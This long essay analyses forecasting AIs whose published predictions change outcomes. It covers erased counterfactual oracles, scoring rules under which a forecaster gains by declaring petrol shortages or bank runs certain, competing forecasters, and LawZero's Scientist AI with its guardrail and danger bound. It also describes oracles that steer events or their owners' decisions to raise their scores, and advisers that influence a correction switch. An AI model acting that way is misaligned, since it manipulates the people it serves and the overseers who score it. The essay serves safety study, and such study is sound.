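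An agent that takes its goal from a baseline world treats a correction as binding only if it would also have been given in that world. But many corrections are responses to what the agent has done. Suppose that an adviser's baseline policy is to recommend nothing, and its real plan has led a bakery to install a new oven that runs all night. The neighbours complain, and the owner tells the adviser to stop the night baking. In the baseline world there is no oven, no noise and no such instruction, so the adviser's goal still rewards profit and has no penalty for noise. The adviser may learn from the complaint that the owner dislikes upsetting the neighbours, but its goal depends on what she would have said in a year without night baking, and she would have said nothing about it.

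A better model of the owner will not fix this, because the agent is following its definition of the goal. The scheme ignores the owner's reaction to the night baking because that reaction would not have occurred in the baseline world, and it would ignore a reaction the adviser had engineered for the same reason.

A baseline policy that asked the owner about each kind of plan the adviser might propose would help, but the goal would cover night baking only if somebody had thought to include a question about it. Splitting the worlds after the oven has arrived would also help, because the owner would then hear the complaints and give the instruction. But a late split also keeps the adviser's earlier influence on her.

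Another fix is a switch that lets the owner abandon the baseline and make whatever goal she has currently installed the adviser's real goal. The adviser has to plan as though nobody will ever use the switch, because otherwise it has a reason to influence her use of it. Holtman's paperclip agent similarly plans as though its terminal no longer matters. The switch returns control to the actual owner, but by then the adviser may have changed how she thinks.

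### Compromises without an optimal rule

Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. When a friend's wishes change, people usually find a way to help that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count. Societies also combine different people's preferences, despite proofs that no method can have every property one would like. AI assistants might manage similar compromises.

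This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks designers need a universal formula before they can build anything, because in a single product a designer can often see which influence is wanted. The trainer's users signed up for nudges, but Bob didn't ask for conspiracy theories. The reply is weaker for an agent that optimises hard. Such an agent may try a thousand ways of putting something and keep whichever changes your mind with the least effort, which a friend wouldn't do. A rule that separates advice from pressure roughly correctly may be good enough for a helper who isn't looking for gaps in it, but training searches for those gaps whether or not anyone intends it to.

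### Which tasks survive

An entry for Armstrong's contest shows the remedy at its least costly. Giammona suggested asking a counterfactual oracle for a proof of an important theorem in a form that a computer can check, with the score depending only on whether the checking program accepts the proof. Nobody has to read the proof or act on it for the score to mean something. The program can even give its verdict before the proof is released, so the designer could score every proof and lose none to erasure. Other tasks pay more:

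| Task | Can a designer score an unread answer? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of something people don't affect, such as rain | Yes | The erased answers |
| Proof that a program can check | Yes, before anyone reads it | Only as safe as the checking program |
| Recommendation whose value follows from a later fact, such as the market stall | Yes | Somebody must know the payoffs in advance |
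| Warning of a preventable harm | Yes | Some preventable harms happen |
| Forecasts for a list of plans or treatments | Only if people carry out listed options without seeing the forecasts | Some bad options get carried out |
| Plan that the agent writes itself | No | Somebody has to read it and judge it, or carry it out |
| Teaching or therapy | No | The influence is the service |

Even Armstrong and O'Rourke abandon hidden answers when the question is which research project to fund. They instead use an oracle that can only choose from a list, and people read its choice. The funders back that project and another chosen at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out, which the funders may judge subjectively. The comparison provides a measure of usefulness, which an unread plan lacks. It also gives the oracle a reason to prefer projects that will impress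 the funders, and the only protection against anything worse is that people wrote the list.

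## Scoring forecasts that people do read

Erasure makes an oracle's forecast honest by hiding it, so the forecast describes a world in which nobody saw it. Several researchers have instead tried changing the scoring and keeping every forecast public. Users would then see every answer, and the forecasts would describe the world they live in.

### The accurate forecast can score worst

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read a high forecast fill their tanks early, so a forecast of p makes the true chance

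q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The only fixed point is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Any other forecast is wrong once people have read it.

Now let the newspaper penalise the forecaster by squared error. If the petrol runs out, which happens with chance q, the penalty is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the penalty is p². The average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

and substituting 0.2 + 0.6p for q gives

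0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

The expected penalty is 0.25 at the fixed point and 0.2 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The fixed point is the only accurate forecast, but it has the highest expected penalty. The forecaster does better by announcing that a shortage is certain, even though one weekend in five then passes without one.

The average penalty is also the sum of two parts, q(1 − q) for how unpredictable the event is and (p − q)² for how inaccurate the forecast is:

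| Forecast | True chance after people read it | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

An extreme forecast adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but saves 0.09 by making the weekend more predictable.

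Changing to another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule (one under which honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence), there is some pattern of influence that has only one fixed point, yet the forecaster does better by reporting something else. It also shows that if the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is an extreme such as 0 or 1.

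### Where different kinds of training end up

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses two terms from a framework that Perdomo and others introduced in 2020. Write f(p) for the true chance after people read p, and L(p, q) for the average penalty of forecasting p when the chance is q. Then p is

- performatively stable if L(p, f(p)) ≤ L(p′, f(p)) for every other forecast p′
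- performatively optimal if L(p, f(p)) ≤ L(p′, f(p′)) for every other forecast p′

A forecast p is stable if no other forecast would have a better expected score in the world that results from people reading p. It is optimal if it has the best expected score when each forecast is scored in the world that results from people reading that forecast. In the petrol example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

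Which of these an AI learns depends on how it is trained. Suppose that after each batch of weekends the newspaper refits the forecaster to the shortages it has just seen. Refitting takes those shortages as given, so the forecasts run 0, 0.2, 0.32, 0.39 and so on towards 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the general case, where training adjusts the forecast but treats the outcome as a constant. Refitting can fail to converge if the forecast's influence is too strong, as with the two traffic oracles whose forecasts swung ever more widely. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers already knew that refitting converges below a certain strength of influence and can fail to converge at exactly that strength.

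Reinforcement learning leads to a different result. If the AI publishes a forecast and is then rewarded based on the outcome, training reinforces the forecasts that received the most reward, even if they did so by influencing the outcome. In the petrol example, that pushes the AI away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or competition between companies might favour forecasters whose records look best. A model trained only on old data might also infer, once deployed, that it can influence the outcomes it forecasts.

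### Fining the forecaster

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit. Let m be the chance of the event before anyone reads the forecast, and let α measure how far a forecast p pulls the chance towards itself, so that the chance becomes αp + (1 − α)m. In the petrol example, α is 0.6 and m is 0.5. An auditor is more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from m, and the expected fine is (k/2)(p − m)², where k grows with the size of the fine. Under squared error, the forecaster's best report is

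m + α(2m − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. The formula requires k to be larger than 4α − 2.

In the petrol example, any k above 0.4 makes 0.5 the best report, but this works only because m is exactly one half. If m is 0.7, the best report is 0.85 when k = 2, which makes the true chance 0.79. When k = 10, the best report is 0.725. Even weak influence distorts the report. With α = 0.2, m = 0.2 and no fine, the best report is 0.1, which makes the true chance 0.18.

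Chan proves that no fine of this kind, however large, makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper rule unless m is 0, 0.5 or 1. The fine for a small lie is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from influencing the outcome is proportional to its size, so the gain always exceeds the fine when the lie is small enough.

Chan proposes to stop rewarding accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed payment minus the expected fine, so its best report is m. But the auditor has to know m at least roughly, or a false forecast will look as plausible as a true one. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A developer could presumably subtract a penalty from the algorithm's training reward, so the auditor's need to know m seems the bigger obstacle.

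The rule also doesn't always produce a forecast that is accurate once people have read it. In another of Chan's models, extreme forecasts make events less predictable, as when supporters of a clear favourite stay at home on election day. If the favourite's chance of winning is 90% before the forecast, publishing 90% reduces it to about 64%. Fixed pay with audits still elicits 90%, as erasure would.

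### A steeper rule for yes/no questions

Oesterheld and colleagues keep the proper scoring rule but choose its shape. Let G(p) be the average score of an accurate forecast when the chance is p. For a yes/no question, their bound on the error of the forecaster's best report comes down to

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

Here f′ is the forecast's influence on the chance. G′, the slope of G, measures what the forecaster gains by moving the chance, and G″, its curvature, measures the penalty for misreporting. A designer who can't reduce the influence can still make the curvature large compared with the slope. The rule with G(p) = e^(Kp) does this at every p when K is large, because the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K.

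With K = 60, the error in the petrol example is at most 0.6/60 = 0.01. The forecaster's best report is 0.525, and the chance becomes 0.515. A designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can bring the report as close to a fixed point as they like by choosing a larger K.

However, this rule penalizes misreporting very unevenly. With K = 60, misreporting by a given amount lowers the forecaster's expected score about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained on this rule would probably learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this fault, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

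With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest error bound that any such rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence. Splitting the question into several yes/no questions doesn't help if one forecaster answers them all and its probabilities must add up to 1, because the sum of the separate scores is itself a proper scoring rule for the whole question.

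To measure the errors under ordinary squared error, they generated 1,000 random patterns of influence over questions with five outcomes and found the best-scoring report in the 948 cases where the computation finished in time. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. All the patterns were linear and the forecaster knew them exactly, so the simulation shows that substantial errors are common in simple settings, but not how often they would occur in practice.

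Where these rules work, they have two advantages over erasure. In the company example, the erased oracle's forecast misses by 1.8, while a forecaster rewarded for reaching the fixed point is right. The rules also score every forecast, so learning doesn't have to wait for rare erasures.

### When several forecasts would come true

Bank runs are harder because more than one forecast can be right. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance p of a run, and the true chance becomes

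p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, some of the forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast of a run | True chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecaster that can say anything gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, because the announcement makes a run almost certain. If it could choose only among accurate forecasts, it would expect the same score from forecasting a 10% chance of a run as from forecasting a 90% chance, even though a run would harm depositors, because the score ignores that harm.

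The steep rule is slightly better because it favours one end. If G rises with the chance of a run, the forecaster's best report is near 0.9. If the designer reverses the rule so that G rises with the chance of survival, the best report is near 0.1. The designer can therefore choose the outcome for a yes/no question, but has to know for each question which end people want. The designer can't choose a fixed point that lies between two others, because it is never the best report under a proper scoring rule.

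Training that takes outcomes as given doesn't favour one fixed point over another in this way. Refitting the bank forecaster leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any above it. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a safety advantage, because the forecaster isn't optimising its choice of fixed point for any goal. But what happens to the bank then depends on how somebody initialised the model. A developer who notices this could choose the starting forecast deliberately, which gives whoever sets up the training a great deal of power.

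One response is to use such forecasters only where there is a single, acceptable fixed point. Discussing an earlier forum version of the work, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one of the researchers agreed that this case is probably safer. But someone must then know how people will react before asking the question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would leave any choice to explicit code outside the forecaster.

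### Accurate forecasts that help nobody

Economists have debated since the 1920s whether public forecasts can be right. According to Perdomo, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that accurate public forecasts can exist, but didn't explain how to find them.

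Perdomo gives a method that works even when a forecast's influence on the outcome is abrupt and unknown. The forecaster plays a repeated game in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Known algorithms keep their accumulated errors small against any opponent, including a public that reacts to the forecast. To make a new forecast, the method picks one of its past forecasting rules at random and applies it. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past rounds. The method assumes that forecasts may affect outcomes but not the facts the forecaster relies on, such as a patient's age.

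Such accuracy can be of little use, as the bridge example shows. A forecast above 5% triggers a repair that cuts the risk of collapse from 30% to 1%, so no single published number can be right. A randomised forecaster can still be right on average if it gives about 14% of bridges a forecast just below 5% and the rest a forecast just above. Out of 10,000 bridges, about 1,380 then go without repair and 414 of those collapse, along with 86 repaired ones. That makes 500 collapses, or 5%, as forecast. If the council had repaired every bridge, only about 100 would have collapsed.

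Perdomo's tests of accuracy can't detect this fault if they treat forecasts of 4.99% and 5.01% as nearly the same. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every such test and still have the largest squared error of any forecaster in the comparison, when each is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts lead to. The petrol forecast of 0.5 is an example, since it is accurate but has the highest penalty in the table. Perdomo sees this as a reason to let forecasts influence events, as when a forecast of illness leads to treatment that prevents it. But the bank example gives us reason to be careful about what the forecaster gains by influencing them.

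A forecaster can also have a good record because its forecasts influenced the people who read them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted two boxes, people took two boxes more often, so its predictions became more accurate although it had learned nothing. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy hardly changed.

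Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to aiming for self-confirming forecasts in public services. If caseworkers refuse training to people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed, and those people do stay unemployed, officials may conclude that nothing could have helped them. In Swiss records, high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most. Zezulka and Genin want a forecast for each option, such as the chance of finding work with and without training, because people who disagree about who deserves a place can still use the same numbers.

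### Forecasting each option separately

For the bridge, this means publishing two numbers, 30% if the council leaves it alone and 1% if the council repairs it. Both stay correct whatever the council does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. They also prove that, without this condition, a designer who knows only which variables affect which can't guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

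In practice the list of actions may be too coarse. Hudson gives the example of a professor choosing where to have lunch. If the forecasts are conditional on the restaurant but not on the dish, a pessimistic forecast for one restaurant can still come true because it leads the professor to order something cheap there.

As in decision markets, a forecaster scored on conditional forecasts can also gain by steering the owner toward a plan whose outcome is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general. They offer two ways to prevent it, both of which need more information than a forecast and an outcome.

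One way is to pay the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out:

reward = value of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score

Both the value and the accuracy score run from 0 to 1, and Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. In the bakery example, plan A is equally likely to make 0 or 12, and plan B always makes 5. Dividing by 12 gives expected values of 0.5 and 0.417, so Δ can be 0.08. If the accuracy score is 1 minus the squared error, honest forecasts lead to plan A and an average reward of 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.56. Understating A's value leads to plan B and a reward of 0.417 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.497, so the forecaster does better by being honest.

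But the owner has to put a value on every outcome and know in advance how much the plans differ. Hudson adds that outcomes can change what the decision-maker wants, or how honestly she can report it. The forecaster also now has a stake in the results, the kind of incentive counterfactual evaluation was supposed to remove.

Their other proposal is to penalise only inaccuracy. In the petrol table, the inaccuracy column is 0 at 0.5 and positive everywhere else, so a forecaster judged on that column alone reports 0.5. To estimate it, somebody has to observe the same situation several times. If the event happens in a share s of n cases with the same forecast p, the estimate is

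(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Suppose ten similar towns get a forecast of 50% and six run out of petrol. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the formula gives the true inaccuracy on average, and the incentive requires only that. The formula needs at least two cases for each action, so it can't score a one-off event, such as how a particular bakery does next year. For the bank, the penalty is 0 at all three fixed points, so the forecaster no longer gains by causing a run, but it doesn't gain by avoiding one either.

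### Making forecasters compete

In Hudson's proposal, two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the world more predictable raises everyone's score, so it doesn't increase anyone's reward. The proposal doesn't require repeated cases or values for outcomes.

Suppose two forecasters both say 5 for plan B. The owner follows the highest forecast she receives for any plan, and the scores are negative squared errors:

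| Forecasts for plan A | Plan chosen | Average scores | Rewards after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | A | −36 and −36 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 and 4 | B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 and 6 | A | −40 and −36 | −4 and +4 |

If both forecasters understate plan A's prospects, they gain nothing, and either can then earn 4 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the owner gets the best plan and an honest forecast of it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

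Forecasts for plans the owner rejects have a weaker guarantee because nobody checks them. She can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random among the plans she would be willing to try. This improves on the earlier remedy of giving every plan some chance, because she never has to try the plan that might burn down the street. If the list of plans is long, she can ask the forecasters to compare one half with the other. She then keeps the better half and repeats until one plan is left, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 plans.

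The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. If one of them knows more about plan B than its rival, it can beat the rival only when the owner picks B, so it has a reason to overstate how good B is. Using copies of one model makes their information more equal, but copies also make the same mistakes, and competing gains a forecaster nothing when its rival is wrong in the same way.

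### Tests so far

Hudson tested the zero-sum competitive rule in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately trained the forecaster in a way that let it gain from its effect on the decision. Without any remedy, forecasts across all the actions at first became more accurate and then much less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, the forecasts and the results both kept improving. In a second test, the rule removed manipulation that a model had already learned. One version, which set two different forecasts from the same model against each other, removed it faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's effect.

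Hudson names richer environments and real data as the next step. Boeken and colleagues tested their inaccuracy estimates on synthetic data, and the results from Chan and from Oesterheld's group are proofs and numerical calculations. Nobody appears to have tried any of these rules on a capable AI model whose forecasts change the outcome.

Work on language models in 2026 comes close to this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses rewards such as squared error to train models to forecast real events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rules as training rewards, starting from the fact that the same report is best under all of them. That is true only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Models trained this way on events they can't affect should learn to forecast them honestly. But if developers kept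 training the same models on the results of forecasts that the public had read, the reward would favour the extremes in the petrol table.

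## Training a forecaster that gets no signal from consequences

The scoring rules above let a forecaster learn how its forecasts affect the world, but are meant to keep it from using that knowledge to raise its score. Another approach is to keep those effects out of training altogether. If no score depends on what a published forecast caused, training cannot reinforce forecasts for their influence.

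### Blind forecasters and counterfactual ones

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its forecast as though nothing in the world depended on that choice, and consequence-aware otherwise. This differs from being counterfactual, which means forecasting a world the oracle did not influence. For example, someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows the question is about a fictional world, but may still choose an answer to impress their friends.

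Take the company that makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p:

| | Consequence-blind | Consequence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast describes the untouched world | Forecasts 6 | May shade the 6 to influence the real company |
| Forecast describes the real world | Predicts how the company will react to the published forecast, without treating that forecast as its own choice | Picks whichever forecast scores best once people have read it |

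Rubi and Johannes conclude that predicting an untouched world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

A blind oracle that describes the real world may have an accurate model of the computer it runs on without identifying that computer as itself. To forecast the profit, it has to predict what the computer will publish, which means modelling a copy of itself that models another copy, and so on. This regress may end at a fixed point, but if there are several, nobody knows which one it will reach. A designer can stop the regress by supplying a rough guess at the computer's output, which amounts to using the simple stand-in discussed earlier.

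The designer could also try to remove the oracle's knowledge that it exists. Rubi and Johannes would prefer this if it worked, but an oracle might infer its own existence from a simple fact, such as that machines can make predictions. Deleting every such fact would be difficult and would probably make the oracle less accurate.

### What old records leave undecided

Records from before the oracle existed fit blind and aware oracles equally well. They also fit several other oracles that would behave differently once people started using them.

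Under a proper scoring rule, an oracle that reports its honest estimate and one that reports whatever will score best give the same forecasts on every old record. But suppose that publishing a forecast of 80% would make an event 80% likely, and publishing 30% would make it 30% likely. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.21 for the second, so the score-maximiser publishes 80%, while the honest oracle has no reason to prefer either.

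An oracle might also care about its total score across all its forecasts. It would then gain from a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximises total accuracy, or from people no longer asking questions if it minimises total error. Or it might care whether each forecast turns out to be right, and use any later opportunity to make the forecast come true. The old records contain no such opportunities.

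Rubi and Johannes suggest that training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler than score-maximising. Both require an estimate of the probabilities, but score-maximising requires a further calculation that brings no extra reward in training. A reader of their post asked why they didn't rely on oracles to optimise only for the current question, which seemed the obvious default. One of them replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody can yet test for it. The simplicity argument is also weaker for a model later trained on human ratings, because that training rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

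### A fixed dataset of who said what

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to restrict the whole training process instead of relying on a good default. The 2025 version of its design, Scientist AI, estimated probabilities on the assumption that its output would be deleted. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the forecaster instead models what will happen if people read its output.

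The developers fix the training dataset in advance, and it contains two kinds of record. A factual observation is a measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proved statement. Everything else enters as a communication act, which records only that a particular source said something at a particular time. If somebody flooded the internet with text claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might learn to repeat the claim. The forecaster described in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the design (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), would only learn more about the people making the claim.

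The forecaster treats whether the claim is true as a hidden fact and infers the probability that it is true from all the evidence. A covering letter that promises large profits from an oven is then evidence about what the adviser wrote. How much the forecaster can learn from it about ovens depends on how reliable such letters have been.

The correct answer to a question is

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

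where y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities the system starts from before it sees any data. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Once the designers have fixed the prior and the dataset, each question has exactly one correct answer, provided its context has some chance of being true. Training minimises a loss that reaches zero only if the forecaster, Q, gives that answer to every question. Nobody can compute these answers exactly for a realistic dataset, so a real forecaster would only approximate them.

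### Removing every signal from deployment

Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal "rewards, penalizes, ranks, or selects" a forecaster because of the consequences of releasing its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The rule removes the reward for making a forecast come true in this way. The forecaster may still learn to predict the consequences of its forecasts, just as it learns to predict anything else.

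The ban covers more than reinforcement learning. Suppose the newspaper in the petrol example has saved two versions of its forecaster, one that forecasts 50% and one that forecasts 100%. If it publishes both for a while and keeps the one with the smaller average penalty, it keeps the second, which scores 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the first. The newspaper has then selected for influence, even though neither version received a reward. If it instead compared them on old records from weekends when nobody read a forecast, it would keep the first, because shortages happened on half of those weekends.

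The design lets developers include records of what earlier forecasts caused in a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. It also forbids them from letting deployment outcomes influence which future forecasters they select. This may be the hardest rule to follow, because customers would expect a company to replace a forecaster with a poor public record, and doing so is selecting on consequences.

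The paper also states the rule formally, using reshufflings of future events that leave the past unchanged and preserve every probability under the prior, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Training satisfies the rule if it treats a forecaster and its reshuffled counterpart alike. Training that rewarded forecasters for bringing about heads would violate the rule, because it would treat the two differently.

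In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast for forecasts between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a forecaster could steer the number by choosing among them. If swapping up and down preserves the prior, a forecaster that respects this symmetry and forecasts 70% at position 3 must forecast 30% at position −3. It can't steer the number towards 5 from everywhere, because that would require forecasts above 50% at both positions. It can steer towards 0 by forecasting 30% at 3 and 70% at −3. Symmetry therefore protects only against steering towards targets that some symmetry of the world moves, and this protection depends on the designers' choice of prior.

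An untrained network breaks such symmetries at random, so Bengio and colleagues ask only that training should not favour one side. They concede that this is hard to check from a model's behaviour. Splitting the loss into two parts may achieve it. The first part fits beliefs that explain the dataset, and the second fits forecasts of the future to those beliefs. A stop-gradient, which Treutlein and Hudson analysed, prevents the second part from changing the beliefs. Bengio's group has not yet shown that this construction satisfies the formal rule.

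### Choosing what to publish

The forecaster treats the release of a forecast as an intervention. It answers questions of the form "What would the chance of a shortage be if the published forecast were q?", written

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where Q̃ stands for the forecast that people actually see. In the petrol example the answers are 20% for a published 0, 50% for 50% and 80% for 100%. Each question has one right answer, so the forecaster never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

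Separate code, called the scaffold, then decides what to publish. It looks for a value of q for which the forecaster's answer is also q. For petrol, only 50% qualifies. The bank has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, and Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. One permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which gives 10%. Fornasiere's group had suggested a choice that ignores consequences, such as the forecast that commits the least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the scaffold would publish 60%, and a run on the bank would be six times as likely as with the 10% forecast.

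If no value qualifies, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the bridge that the council repairs whenever the forecast exceeds 5%, that is a figure just above 5%. The council then repairs the bridge, which lowers the true chance to 1%, so the forecast is about 4 points too high. A forecast of 5% or less would be at least 25 points too low, because the chance without repairs is 30%. The bridge gets repaired only by luck. If the council repaired bridges only when the forecast exceeded 25%, the closest forecast would be 25%, which is 5 points too low, and the council would not repair the bridge.

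Before publishing an answer, the scaffold also runs a guardrail, which uses the forecaster to estimate the chance of a harm named by the designers, both with and without the answer. The guardrail converts the two probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the forecaster puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%. If we suppose that the chance would be 1% without an answer, the log-odds rise by 3.75, and the user gets no forecast.

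The comparison with silence uses doing nothing as its baseline, and doing nothing can be harmful. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. Withholding a warning about a failing bridge is one of those cases.

### The bound on dangerous forecasters

Even if the correct answers are harmless, training might stop at a forecaster that gives different ones. The paper therefore bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous forecaster at any given step:

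P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here a forecaster counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set amount, compared with never publishing anything. Both log-odds are calculated from the correct posterior, P_n.

The paper defines the two factors by sorting all possible forecasters into bands with about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous forecasters in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. The bound follows because, after training, no band's dangerous share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands can't either.

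As an example with invented numbers, if at most one forecaster in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, for a mental-health chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, its guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of forecasters made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C_bad to be modest because training receives no signal about consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous forecasters only by accident, through features that happen to correlate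 with danger, such as gradient size.

The argument about R_shell is the weaker of the two, because a network's errors are rarely independent. A single bad habit, such as treating any friendly reply as safe, could produce all 10,000 errors. To use invented numbers again, if one forecaster in 10,000 has this habit, R_shell is at least 1 in 10,000, and with C_bad at 1,000 the bound is no better than 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous forecasters could be common if the relevant errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. But the intuition that the share of dangerous forecasters must be tiny comes mostly from multiplying many small probabilities together.

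Nobody can compute either factor directly. The paper proposes training many forecasters, searching for dangerous ones with similar losses, and counting them. This test could disprove a claim about the factors, but finding no dangerous forecasters would not establish that R_shell is small. For readers who doubt the bound, the paper also has a simpler result, that a forecaster trained until it matches P_n is as safe behind the guardrail as P_n itself.

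That result still depends on the guardrail being adequate over a whole deployment. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.05, and 1,000 answers each raise them by 0.01. If the increases add up, the chance of harm rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 18%. The paper treats adequacy as a condition that somebody must check for each deployment.

### What the proof excludes

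The bound applies to a single forecaster that goes wrong because of its hidden goals. It doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, people using an honest forecaster to do harm, or questions designed to trick the forecaster. But recording hostile text as something that somebody wrote should help against instructions hidden in it.

The proof also doesn't cover several interacting forecasters. Two scaffolds could both settle on a 90% chance of a bank run, like the two oracles that both forecast a bank's failure. A criterion that prefers the safer forecast doesn't help if each scaffold has to take the other's 90% forecast as given.

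The prior and the dataset are also assumed to be neutral. Someone who engineered either could make the correct posterior steer events towards harm, and a perfectly trained forecaster would reproduce the fault. The theorem defines danger relative to the same posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

Agents built on top of the forecaster are the most important exclusion for forecast-based rewards, because any agent that earns such rewards is one of them.

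### Paying an agent on an honest forecast

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summed up the approach as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". This is a reasonable hope for the forecaster itself, but an agent rewarded by the forecaster is a different system, and its reward still depends on its own actions.

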